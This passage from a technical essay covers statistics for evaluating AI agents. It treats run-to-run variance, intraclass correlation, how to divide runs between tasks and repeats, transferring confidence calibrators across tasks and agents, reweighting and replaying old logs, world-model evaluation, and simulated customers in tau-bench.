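Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much an agent's success rate varies by chance alone. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the programs that carry out the model's tool calls) and two settings for the randomness of the model's output. Each of the twelve configurations attempted all 500 tasks ten times. The difference in success rate between a configuration's best and worst passes over the tasks ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If an agent's mean confidence stayed the same across passes, its signed gap would vary by the same amount.

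Choosing the least random setting did not reduce the variation for any combination of model and scaffold. Small differences in how the provider's hardware adds up numbers can still change a word, after which the runs diverge. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its plan slightly differently. In one run it searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

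To compare two agents, let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the success rate between passes and $\Delta$ the true difference. With 80% power at the 5% level, each agent needs

$$m = 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

passes. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, so detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 passes per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Bjarnason and colleagues call each pass a "run", but it contains 500 attempts. Nine passes by each of two agents are 9,000 attempts, or about 3.8 billion tokens. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, that would cost about \$34,000 without caching and \$9,000 with 90% of the input cached. A 1-point improvement would take 15 billion tokens.

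This calculation covers only chance variation on the same 500 tasks. It can show that one agent is better on those tasks, but not that it would be better on 500 others. Suppose an agent is 2 points better on average, but its advantage varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points. The choice of tasks then adds a standard error of $20/\sqrt{500} = 0.9$ points, which more passes can't reduce. With nine passes, the power to show an advantage on new tasks is about 42%, compared with 80% on the same 500 tasks. With unlimited passes, it would still be only 61%.

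Reaching 80% would take about 1,270 tasks if each agent runs every task nine times, or about 5,200 if each agent runs every task once. The second design needs fewer than half as many runs in total.

### What a repeat is worth

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much repeated runs of a task resemble each other. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of success rates between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance of outcomes within a task,

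$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2} .$$

An ICC of 1 means every repeat of a task has the same outcome. An ICC of 0 means all tasks are equally hard, so repeating a task is as informative as trying a new one.

Let $V$ be the total variance of one outcome. The average of $T$ runs on one task has variance $V\,[\mathrm{ICC} + (1-\mathrm{ICC})/T]$, because repetition averages out only the variation within the task. Averaging over $n$ tasks divides this by $n$. Setting the result equal to $V/n_{\text{eff}}$, the variance for $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent runs, gives the effective sample size:

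$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nT}{1+(T-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}} .$$

With 100 tasks run four times each and an ICC of 0.6, the effective sample size is 400/2.8, or about 143. The 300 repeat runs add as much information as running about 43 new tasks once each.

| Runs per task (100 tasks) | ICC 0.3 | ICC 0.6 | ICC 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 154 | 125 | 114 |
| 4 | 211 | 143 | 123 |
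| 8 | 258 | 154 | 128 |
| Unlimited | 333 | 167 | 133 |

The effective sample size of $n$ tasks can't exceed $n/\mathrm{ICC}$, however often the agent repeats them. At an ICC of 0.6, a study that needs the equivalent of 157 independent runs can use 157 tasks once, 110 tasks four times (440 runs) or 100 tasks eleven times (1,100 runs). The 50 airline tasks can't reach 157, because their limit is 83. Unlimited repeats would reduce the smallest signed gap a study can reliably detect with them only from 0.18 to 0.14.

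For calibration, the relevant ICC is that of confidence minus outcome, not of the outcome alone. The two are equal for an agent that always reports 0.7. If an agent reported its exact success rate on each task, its errors would be pure chance and their ICC would be zero, so a repeat would be as useful for estimating the signed gap as a run on a new task. Real agents usually fall between these two cases, so the ICC of the outcomes is often a cautious choice for planning.

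### ICCs measured on agents

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents on questions from two test sets, GAIA and FRAMES, 64 times per question. GAIA questions have three levels of difficulty and can require calculation, web searches and several tools. FRAMES questions require facts from several documents, and the researchers used 50 of the 824.

| Questions | GPT-4o with search | GPT-5 with search |
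|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 (53 questions) | 0.561 | 0.774 |
| GAIA level 2 (86 questions) | 0.662 | 0.745 |
| GAIA level 3 (26 questions) | 0.304 | 0.629 |
| FRAMES (50 questions) | 0.735 | 0.496 |

The other six models tested on FRAMES had ICCs between those of the two in the table. GPT-5 had the higher ICC on GAIA and the lower one on FRAMES, so an ICC measured for one agent on one set of tasks may not apply to other agents or tasks.

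Bjarnason and colleagues did not report ICCs, but their results can be used to estimate them for coding. One agent succeeded on 34.4% of tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. Its variance within tasks is therefore about 500 × 0.015² = 0.11, about half the total variance of 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.23, so its ICC is about 0.5. The same calculation gives an ICC of about 0.74 for their strongest model with the simpler scaffold. Both estimates are rough because each standard deviation comes from ten passes and is uncertain by about a quarter.

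Mustahsan and colleagues give two formulas for uncertainty that don't agree. The first is a simple standard error, $\sqrt{\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)/(nT)}$, for $n$ tasks run $T$ times each with success rate $\hat\mu$. It treats every repeat as an independent run. The second splits the variance into $\sigma_b^2/n$ for differences between tasks and $\sigma_w^2/(nT)$ for differences between repeats of the same task, so more repeats correctly reduce only the second term. GPT-5 answered 77.3% correctly on FRAMES over 3,200 runs, for which the simple formula gives a margin of ±1.5 points. The interval in their results table is ±8.5 points, which is consistent with the split variance, so the simple formula's margin is nearly six times too narrow.

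Their ICC estimates are also too high when there are few repeats. For GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level, the estimate fell from 0.428 with two repeats to 0.304 with 64. The method uses the variance of the task averages as the variance between tasks, but with $T$ repeats, the variance of the averages also includes $1/T$ of the variance within tasks. With two repeats, the method would estimate a true ICC of 0.60 as about 0.67.

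A pilot study with two runs per task can avoid this bias. If the two runs disagree on a share $D$ of the tasks and the overall success rate is $p$, then

$$\mathrm{ICC} \approx 1-\frac{D}{2p(1-p)} .$$

For example, if an agent succeeds 60% of the time and its two runs have different outcomes on 19 of 100 tasks, the ICC is 1 − 0.19/0.48, or about 0.60.

### Dividing 400 runs

For a fixed number of runs, the within-task part of the variance, $\sigma_w^2/(nT)$, is the same however the runs are divided between tasks and repeats. The between-task part, $\sigma_b^2/n$, shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The table shows ways to divide 400 runs for an ICC of 0.6 and a variance of 0.2 for confidence minus outcome.

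| Tasks × repeats | Effective sample size | Smallest signed gap detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 400 × 1 | 400 | 0.06 |
| 200 × 2 | 250 | 0.08 |
| 100 × 4 | 143 | 0.10 |
| 50 × 8 | 77 | 0.14 |
| 25 × 16 | 40 | 0.20 |

Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same conclusion with an example in which running 100 tasks four times each gives a 68% lower standard error than running 10 tasks 40 times each. Their example assumes that the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, an ICC of 0.83, which is higher than any they measured. The conclusion doesn't depend on this assumption, because the reduction is still 61% at their lowest measured ICC, 0.304.

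### When tasks are scarce or expensive

Repeats are the only way to add runs once a study has used every available task. They can also be the better choice earlier if new tasks cost money to create. Let $a$ be the price of creating a task and $c$ the price of one run, including its label and any extra sampling. The total cost is then $n(a + cT)$, and the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from

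$$T = \sqrt{\frac{a}{c}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{ICC}}{\mathrm{ICC}}}$$

runs per task. When tasks are free, this formula gives a value below 1, so the best choice is a single run of each.

In *EnactToM* (2026), which tests whether simulated robots can reason about what others know, producing one usable task cost \$9.70, because checks rejected most of the candidates. A run cost \$0.256 with GPT-5.4 and \$0.002 with a small Gemini model. At an ICC of 0.6, the best design would run each new task about five times with GPT-5.4 and about 57 times with Gemini. But a run took about 16 minutes on average, so time may limit the number of repeats before money does.

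The same reasoning applies to studies that compare methods for improving an agent. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) examined what they call agent evolution, in which a method repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions, memory or code and keeps the versions that score higher. The final score varies because repeating the process produces a different agent, and because the same agent scores differently when tested again. They measured both kinds of variation with 1,030 independent evolutions and more than 2.1 million test runs.

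Across 171 results in nine earlier papers, a new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, with the middle half between 1.2 and 6.6 points. The table shows how many complete evolutions each method needs for a comparison with 80% power.

| Test set | 1.2-point lead | 3.4-point lead | 6.6-point lead | 3.4-point lead, each final agent tested many times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
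| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 | 3 |

The figures in every column except the last are for a single test of each final agent on the whole test set. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, most of the variation comes from testing, so testing each final agent many times would reduce the requirement from 23 evolutions to about 3. Testing each one four times would reduce it to about 3 + 20/4 = 8.

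Each evolution on Terminal-Bench takes about 43 million tokens, and each test covers 53 tasks. Testing 8 evolutions four times each, instead of 23 once each, saves 645 million tokens on evolution and adds 477 runs of a single task. This uses fewer tokens overall unless each of those runs takes more than about 1.35 million tokens, three times the SWE-bench average. On OfficeQA and ALFWorld, repeated testing can reduce the number of evolutions only by about half, because evolution produces more varied agents there. As with the coding agents, these numbers apply to a fixed set of test tasks.

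Training an agent to state better confidences adds the same kind of variation. Hathidara's two pairs of repeated trainings imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.05 in AUROC. At that level, detecting a true difference of 0.05 between two training methods would take about 16 trainings of each. Two pairs give only a very weak estimate of the standard deviation, but they show that a single training of each method isn't enough.

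### When the success rate of each task matters

An agent's average success rate over many tasks may not show how consistent it is. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues succeeded in 34.4% of its runs. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. In *CFAgentBench*, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 67% of its runs but completed only 38% of the tasks in all five attempts. The share of tasks completed every time matters most to an operator who needs the same invoice handled correctly each month, and it can only be measured with repeated runs.

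Estimating the success rate of a single task takes many repeats. If the true rate is 0.5, ten runs give a 95% margin of about ±0.31, and a margin of ±0.10 takes 96 runs. Fewer repeats per task are enough to test whether a score separates successful attempts from failed ones at the same task, because the results can be combined across tasks. But a task contributes only if its runs include at least one success and one failure. For a task with a 90% success rate, two runs produce such a mix 18% of the time, and eight runs produce one 57% of the time. A pilot can identify the tasks with intermediate success rates, where further repeats are most useful for this comparison.

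### When the confidence score needs several runs

The extra sampling cost $q$ is small if the agent states its confidence at the end of a run. Asking a model to reread the finished transcript and judge it costs a little more. If a 50,000-token transcript is still cached, a 500-token judgment from GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about \$0.04. Ten judgments would cost \$0.40, less than half the price of a coding run with most of its input cached. We could learn from them how much the model's judgment varies, but not whether a new attempt would end the same way.

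Scores based on agreement require complete extra runs. Bouchard and Chauhan used three for every task, so $q = 3c$. Scoring one run on each of 157 airline tasks would cost about \$276 instead of \$69, and doing the same for 157 cyber range tasks would cost about \$105,500. The extra runs don't need labels. If a person labels each scored run for \$5, the airline labels cost \$785, and the extra runs raise the total by about a quarter.

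The run that supplies the outcome should not be one of the runs used to compute the score. Suppose that every run has an even chance of success on every task, that all successful runs end with the same database, and that each failed run ends with a different wrong one. A researcher runs each task four times and uses the size of the largest matching group as the score. If the outcome comes from one of those four runs, the AUROC is about 0.77, because a success adds to the matching group. If it comes from a fifth run, the AUROC is 0.5, because all tasks are equally hard and the score can't predict whether a new run will succeed.

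The fifth run is the right test for an operator who rehearses a booking change in a copy of the system and then makes the real change once. An operator who instead accepts one of four finished runs can also see whether that run matches the others. The score should still count only matches with the other three runs, because otherwise a run that matches none of them would get 0.25 for matching itself.

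Each of the four runs can serve in turn as the labelled run, with its score computed from the other three. This gives four scores per task without extra runs, but it requires four labels. The scores within a task are closely related, so a bootstrap must resample whole tasks.

Comparing an agreement score with a stated confidence is expensive because it takes many tasks and several runs of each. Detecting an AUROC difference of 0.05 takes about 890 tasks if the failure rate is 30% and the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.5. At four runs per task, that is 3,560 runs, which would cost about \$1,600 at the airline price and \$11,600 at the SWE-bench price. The airline set has only 50 tasks and SWE-bench Verified only 500, so neither has enough tasks to detect this difference, whatever the budget.

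## Borrowing trajectories from other tasks, other agents and old logs

A study that runs out of tasks may be able to reuse runs that already exist. An operator may have thousands of logs from past customers, and public leaderboards publish other agents' runs with their outcomes. These runs cost almost nothing, but reusing them requires an assumption about what has stayed the same.

Reusing logs of the same agent on similar tasks, such as using retail conversations to help calibrate an airline agent, assumes that runs with a given score, say 0.8, succeed equally often on both. Reusing a calibrator from other tasks or another agent assumes that warning signs, such as hesitant wording or repeated searches, predict failure equally well in the new setting. Using logs to predict how a new agent would have performed assumes the most, because the new agent would take actions that the logs don't contain,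 and someone must work out how the tools would have responded.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reuses a model's own logs. Its method, XConf, stores graded past attempts, retrieves the ones most similar to the current task, and has the model reread them before it estimates its confidence. Across nine benchmarks and four models, XConf matched or beat a score based on agreement among ten samples, at a tenth of the generation cost. Shuffling the stored outcomes made the estimate useless, so the benefit came from knowing which attempts had succeeded. Calibration improved as the record grew. XConf reduces repeated sampling, but every stored attempt has to be graded.

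### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

Zhang and colleagues designed Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC) for small sets of labelled runs. It starts from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words and summarizes them in 48 features. Nineteen describe how these probabilities change during the run, 14 describe the first and last steps, ten describe how steady the probabilities are within a step, and five describe the run's length and structure. A logistic regression turns the features $x$ into a probability of success:

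$$c = \sigma(w^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

The fitting procedure chooses weights $w$ that predict the outcomes well, with a penalty for large weights. One version penalizes the squares of the weights, which shrinks all 48, while the other penalizes their absolute values, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The second, "reduced" version kept about 14 features on 500 runs of SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and about five on the 165 runs of GAIA.

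The penalty matters because there are few failures to learn from. The Brier scores on SimpleQA imply a success rate of roughly 80%, so 100 runs would contain about 20 failures with which to fit 48 weights. Zhang and colleagues compared HTC with five calibrators that were more flexible, using 100 to 400 SimpleQA runs. Two were neural networks that read the raw sequence of probabilities. The other three, a small neural network, a set of decision trees and a Gaussian process, used the same 48 features as HTC. HTC had a lower average error, and its results varied much less.

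*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared calibrators in nine combinations of model and environment. Methods that use the model's internal activations had the best AUROC and Brier score in all nine, ahead of HTC, which usually beat a calibrated average of the word probabilities. Activation-based calibrators are harder to reuse, however, because a calibrator fitted to one model's activations can't be applied directly to a model with a different internal structure.

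### From one set of tasks to another

Zhang and colleagues then fitted HTC on one set of tasks and applied it to others without refitting. The agent used GPT-4.1 throughout, so only the tasks changed. The table compares the reduced version of HTC with one fitted on the target tasks.

| Fitted on → applied to | ECE, borrowed | ECE, direct | AUROC, borrowed | AUROC, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
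| SimpleQA → GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro → StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro → MATH500 | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.792 | 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro → HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions on many subjects, StrategyQA contains questions that need several unstated steps of reasoning, and MATH500 contains competition math problems. HLE contains questions that are hard even for experts.

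The HotpotQA result shows that a borrowed calibrator can work about as well as a direct one. It doesn't show that the borrowed one is better, because their ECEs differ by only about 0.012, which is roughly the standard deviation expected from chance with 500 runs and ten bins. When the agent used GPT-4o instead, the same transfer from SimpleQA to HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.141.

The borrowed calibrator had a lower ECE than direct fitting in only five of the 56 possible transfers between the eight sets of tasks. One of those five, from GPQA to GAIA, had an AUROC of 0.54, so it ranked the runs little better than chance. On average, transfer harmed calibration much more than ranking. The mean ECE over all 56 transfers was 0.24, compared with 0.07 for direct fitting, while the mean AUROC fell only from 0.72 to 0.66.

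In the clearest example, HLE, the borrowed calibrator ranked runs as well as the direct one, but its ECE was 16 times as high. If every score were 0.504 too high and otherwise as informative as the direct scores, the Brier score would rise from 0.090 to 0.090 + 0.504² = 0.344. The measured value was 0.349, so nearly all of the increase came from a uniform shift in the scores, which leaves their order unchanged.

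Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to different patterns of reasoning, and the success on StrategyQA to its short answers, which resemble multiple choice. A simpler explanation may be the agent's success rate on each benchmark. Judging by the direct calibrators' Brier scores, that rate was about 85% on MMLU-Pro and similar on StrategyQA, but only about 10% on HLE.

### Why a changed success rate breaks calibration

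Suppose a certain tool error is three times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Bayes' rule gives the odds of success after observing evidence $x$:

$$\frac{P(\text{success}\mid x)}{P(\text{failure}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid\text{success})}{P(x\mid\text{failure})} \times \frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})} .$$

If 80% of runs succeed, the odds of success before the error are 4 to 1. The error divides them by three, which lowers the probability of success to 57%. On harder tasks with a success rate of 20%, the same error lowers it to 8%. A calibrator fitted on the easier tasks would still give 57%, although the error is equally informative in both cases.

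If only the success rate has changed, the correction is to multiply the odds for every run by

$$r = \frac{\text{odds of success on the new tasks}}{\text{odds of success on the old tasks}} .$$

In the example, $r$ is 0.25/4 = 1/16, which lowers 57% to 8%. An operator who knows the new success rate, perhaps from a leaderboard, can apply the correction without labelling any runs.

The correction can also go too far. On HLE, 10% of runs succeeded and the borrowed scores were 0.5 too high, so they must have averaged about 0.6. Moving from a success rate of 85% to 10% gives an $r$ of about 1/50, which would lower a score of 0.6 to 0.03, below the actual 10%. Apparently the features already reflected some of the extra difficulty, so the calibrator had lowered its scores part of the way before the correction.

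Fitting the correction on a few labelled runs from the new tasks avoids this problem. *EarlyEval* uses Platt scaling, which fits the same log-odds line as the earlier test for miscalibration and replaces each score with the fitted probability. The intercept raises or lowers all the scores, and the slope spreads them out or pulls them together. If the slope is fixed at 1, the researcher only has to choose the intercept that makes the average score equal the observed success rate. The remaining error then comes mostly from estimating that rate. For a true success rate of 10%, the observed rate has a standard error of 0.06 with 25 runs and 0.03 with 100. Twenty-five labelled HLE runs would therefore typically reduce the average gap from 0.50 to about 0.05. About 7% of such samples would contain no successes, which would push every score to zero. Adding half a success and half a failure to the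 counts is safer because it prevents this.

The slope takes far more data to estimate, so with only 25 to 50 target runs, adjusting the intercept alone is the better choice.

Neither adjustment can repair a poor ranking if the slope is positive. Zhang and colleagues' GPQA calibrator had an AUROC of 0.505 on StrategyQA, which is about chance. An operator in that position needs different features or a new calibrator, and more labelled runs to fit it.

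### A general calibrator

Zhang and colleagues also pooled about 3,450 runs from seven sets of tasks to fit a General Agent Calibrator. Success rates differ widely between these sets, so the calibrator has to estimate from a run how hard the task was. They tested it on GAIA without using any GAIA outcomes to fit it.

| Calibrator | Fitted on GAIA outcomes | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
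| General, reduced | No | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |
| Direct, reduced | Yes | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |
| Transfer from knowledge questions | No | 0.255 | 0.273 | 0.620 |
| Word probabilities in the last step | No | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.607 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the general calibrator had the best ECE. But 165 tasks are too few to show that it is better calibrated than the direct calibrator. With ten bins and a success rate near one half, even perfectly calibrated scores would average an ECE of about 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference of 0.024 is therefore about what chance would produce. The paper's error margins, 0.006 and 0.010, come from refitting with different random seeds and don't include the variation from which tasks happen to be in the set.

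Direct fitting had the better Brier score and AUROC, but those differences are also inconclusive. The AUROCs differed by 0.039. Each has a standard error of about 0.04, and the difference has about the same standard error if the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5. The general calibrator therefore roughly matched the direct one, which is still useful because the direct calibrator needed about 130 labelled GAIA runs for each fit. Its advantage over transfer from knowledge questions alone is much larger, 0.137 in ECE, and is unlikely to be due to chance.

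Pooling also makes AUROC look better than it is for any one job. HTC's AUROC was 0.843 on the seven sets combined, higher than on any one of them. Part of the difference probably comes from distinguishing runs in easy sets from runs in hard ones, which would not help an airline whose agent handles only booking changes.

### From one agent to another

The HTC transfers changed the tasks but kept the agent's model, whereas *EarlyEval* keeps the benchmark and changes the agent. It trains two predictors on other agents' runs and stops a new agent's run as soon as the outcome seems clear. One predictor estimates the probability of success and the other the probability of failure, using signs such as repeated commands, edits and test results.

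On SWE-bench Verified, the researchers held out each of 16 models in turn and trained on the other 15. With a threshold of 0.95, the system stopped about 35% of runs, correctly predicted the outcomes of 95% of those, and changed an agent's measured success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average. The system needs finished runs on the same benchmark, so it can't help with a new set of tasks.

The predictor transferred less well to a new scaffold than to a new model. On the command-line tasks of TerminalBench, with a confidence threshold of 0.85, 82% of predicted successes were correct when the training data contained no runs by the same model, but only 69% were correct when it contained no runs with the same scaffold. Each of these predictions had a confidence of at least 0.85, so the predictor was overconfident by at least 0.03 with a new model and 0.16 with a new scaffold. Predicted failures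 were correct 88% of the time with a new model and 92% with a new scaffold, but with a new scaffold the system stopped less than half as many runs as actually failed.

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, a single-author study from September 2026, looked for agents on which early outcome predictors are badly calibrated. It used 4,989 recorded runs by ten agents on the 500 SWE-bench tasks, training the predictors on nine agents and testing them on the tenth. With a threshold of 0.95, the predictors stopped 2,822 runs. Their predictions of success were overconfident by 0.019 on average, and their predictions of failure by 0.106.

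Correcting the odds for each agent's actual success rate reduced the gap for predicted failures from 0.106 to 0.042. This is weak evidence for the correction because nearly all of the improvement comes from one agent, gemini-3-pro. The logs record every one of its runs as a success, so all 25 of its predicted failures were wrong. Correcting for a 100% success rate sets their probability of failure to zero, which removes the error. Of the other 332 predicted failures, 305 were correct, and the gap for these was already 0.042 before any correction. Gemini-3-pro's perfect record on hundreds of coding tasks may also be due to faulty labels in the borrowed logs.

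The audit then left out two agents at a time and applied one shared predictor to both, so differences between them could not come from separate training. Across the eligible pairs, the median difference in calibration gap was 0.018 for predicted successes and 0.039 for predicted failures, both below the 0.05 threshold the study had set in advance for widespread differences. But after the success-rate correction, predicted successes for gpt-5-mini were still overconfident by 0.138, and predicted failures for claude-opus-4.6 by 0.111.

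Both errors appeared no matter which eligible agent was left out alongside the target, with nine choices for gpt-5-mini and eight for claude-opus-4.6. The errors therefore don't depend on one particular training set, but the repeated tests reuse the same target runs and add no new outcomes. The error for gpt-5-mini is well supported, since about 51 of its 235 predicted successes were wrong in the initial test. The error for claude-opus-4.6 is based on 41 predicted failures, about six of them wrong, and it was among the largest of 20 combinations of agent and predictor.

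Neither error clearly reappeared on TerminalBench, where the predictor never became confident enough to predict a success for gpt-5-mini. For claude-opus-4.6, the gap across 45 predicted failures was 0.062, with an interval from −0.109 to 0.256, which is too wide to confirm the error or rule it out.

The study reports no AUROC, so we can't tell whether the predictors still ranked runs well for the agents on which they were miscalibrated. It also didn't test any way to refit the predictors. But checking calibration on the new agent would have been feasible. Before the correction, the gap for gpt-5-mini was 0.186, and detecting a gap of that size takes about 39 predicted successes. The agent would produce those in roughly 80 runs if the operator lets them finish.

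### Reweighting old runs

Old runs may also come from a different mix of tasks. Suppose an operator has 800 labelled retail runs and 200 airline runs, and expects equal numbers of each in future. Each retail run gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each airline run a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The signed gap and the Brier score then become weighted averages. This is importance weighting, and it costs precision because a few runs count for more than the rest. The effective sample size is

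$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{800 \times 0.39 + 200 \times 6.25} \approx 640 .$$

Weighting works well here because each run gets only one adjustment. It assumes that new airline runs behave like old ones, and it can't help with hotel bookings if the logs contain none.

Estimating how a new agent would perform from an old agent's logs requires a separate adjustment for every action. The weight of a run is

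$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)} ,$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that an agent takes action $a_t$ after the history $h_t$. Runs that the new agent would be likely to produce count for more.

Suppose an agent chooses between two tools at each step. The old agent picks each tool half the time, and the new one picks the first tool 70% of the time. Each step then multiplies an old run's weight by 1.4 or 0.6, with equal probability. These factors average 1, but their squares average (1.96 + 0.36)/2 = 1.16. After $T$ steps, the effective sample size from $n$ old runs is about $n/1.16^T$. The table shows this size for 1,000 old runs.

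| New agent's preference for one tool | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 822 | 676 | 141 |
| 70% | 476 | 227 | below 1 |
| 80% | 215 | 46 | below 1 |

A value below 1 means that one run with a very large weight determines the estimate. At 70%, the variance of the weights grows to about $1.16^{50}$, or roughly 1,700, so 100,000 old runs would count as only about 60.

Real agents differ by much more than this. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured the weights for agents on four kinds of tasks and found that they spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate within a sensible range, but for the longer tasks the estimate then depended on a single run. An estimator that combines the weights with a learned prediction of the score gave values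 as large as 6 × 10²⁰ for a score that can't exceed 1.

Gonuguntla (2026) points out in *The Replay Gap* that an agent's actions are free text, so the old agent may assign almost no probability to the exact command the new agent would write. The logs then contain no suitable run to reweight. Providers of closed models may not disclose these probabilities. Calibration also requires the new agent's confidence scores, but old logs contain only the old agent's. Even perfect weights would recover the new agent's success rate but not the confidence it would have reported.

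### Replaying logs with a different model

Some developers switch between a cheap model and an expensive one during a run. They could test a switching rule without new runs by looking up what the other model did in logs of its earlier runs and assuming that the rest of the run would have gone the same way. Gonuguntla tested this assumption by actually making the switches.

The experiment used a small and a larger Qwen model on six sets of 30 SWE-bench tasks, with about 900 runs. For each task, one model completed a run. The software then rebuilt the computer's state at 30% or 70% of the way through that run by re-executing the recorded commands, and the other model continued from there. As a control, the original model also continued from the same point. The table shows the share of the remaining recorded actions that the new run matched before it first differed. After that first difference,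 a replay may evaluate the model in situations that never occurred.

| Point and direction of the switch | After switching models | Same model continues |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, small to large | 3% | 27% |
| 30%, large to small | 8% | 74% |
| 70%, small to large | 34% | 63% |
| 70%, large to small | 39% | 86% |

After about three quarters of the early switches, the first action was different. The small model also often departed from its own recording, even at the least random setting, so the switch did not cause all of the divergence. The measure is also strict. Two commands that do the same thing but differ by one character count as different, and everything after them counts as invalid. Some replayed states may therefore have been close enough to be useful.

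Gonuguntla also tried to predict the outcome of each switched run from the new model's own logged run on the same task. The predictions were right at least 97% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. All three switched runs that succeeded had been predicted to fail, and both runs predicted to succeed failed. Always predicting failure would have produced three errors instead of five.

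Only three of the 356 switched runs succeeded, and replay predicted success in only two, so these runs are weak evidence about how well replay predicts outcomes. Even a moderately useful predictor could easily miss all three successes. Those successes came from only two tasks, and the models solved between 0% and 3% of tasks in their original runs. The results on actions are much firmer, but they come from two small models with limited memory and one scaffold. Stronger agents that often find the same fix might reach the same outcome by different routes.

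The experiment also shows a safer way to reuse logs. The software repeated 11,702 recorded actions, and 99.99% gave the same return code. An operator can therefore restart a coding run at the 70% point and pay for only the last 30% of its steps, although the model still has to read the earlier ones. The new ending is a real outcome from the current agent. Several endings from one starting point share most of their history, so a bootstrap should resample them as a group. This doesn't work if the early steps included messages to a real customer, who can't be returned to an earlier state.

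### Simulating the environment

Researchers can train a model to predict how the environment would respond to a new action, instead of looking up what happened in the logs. Liu and colleagues built such a model, called a world model, for question answering, simulated science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. They trained it on 256 to 744 logged runs per setting. The new agent chooses an action, the world model generates a compressed version of the next observation, and the two alternate until the world model predicts that the run has ended. The world model also predicts the score, so the evaluation needs no access to the real environment.

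To test the method, Liu and colleagues made weaker versions of each agent by replacing 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. They ran every version in the real environment to check whether the world model had ranked them correctly. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for no relationship, averaged 0.82 over six configurations and was never below 0.67. The best of the five older methods averaged 0.48.

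This result is encouraging, but the test was easy because an agent that acts at random should be much worse than the original. An operator usually has to choose between two competent agents. Five of the six correlations were also calculated from only five points each. For one household agent, the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00. The results for that agent and another on the same tasks depended on averaging five repetitions of the simulation. For single repetitions, the average correlations were only 0.34 and 0.38.

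The estimated scores themselves were far too high.

| Agent | True score, no random actions | Estimate | True score, all random actions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| Science experiments | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| Household, first version | 0.153 | 0.554 | 0.000 | 0.541 |
| Household, third version | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
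| Online shopping | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

For the first household agent, the true success rate fell from 15% to zero, while the estimate fell by about one percentage point. An operator who used the estimate of 0.554 to correct a borrowed calibrator would make it overconfident by about 0.40. Part of the error may come from the training procedure for predicting the score, which repeated successful runs five times and, for the household tasks, gave successes and failures equal total weight. That would push the prediction for a typical run towards 0.5 even if few runs succeed.

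Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the ranking of agents, not the accuracy of their scores. They suggest using the world model to shortlist agents and then doing a small number of real runs with the best ones. Real runs are also the only way to check the simulation, because they found no consistent relationship between how well a world model predicted held-out logs and how accurately it estimated a new agent's performance.

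## Replacing people with simulated users

Each test run of a customer service agent needs a customer. Benchmarks such as τ-bench simulate only the customer, using a second language model, and give the agent working tools and databases. Learned world models instead imitate the tools and databases.

### How a language model plays the customer

In τ-bench, the model that simulates the customer receives a written instruction, hidden from the agent, that sets out the customer's identity, goal and preferences. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can only do the return or the exchange, the customer prefers whichever saves more money. The model reads the conversation so far, but not the agent's tool calls, and writes the customer's next message. The conversation ends when the model outputs a stop signal, and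 a program then checks the database. Yao and colleagues revised the instructions after trial runs until each allowed only one correct outcome.

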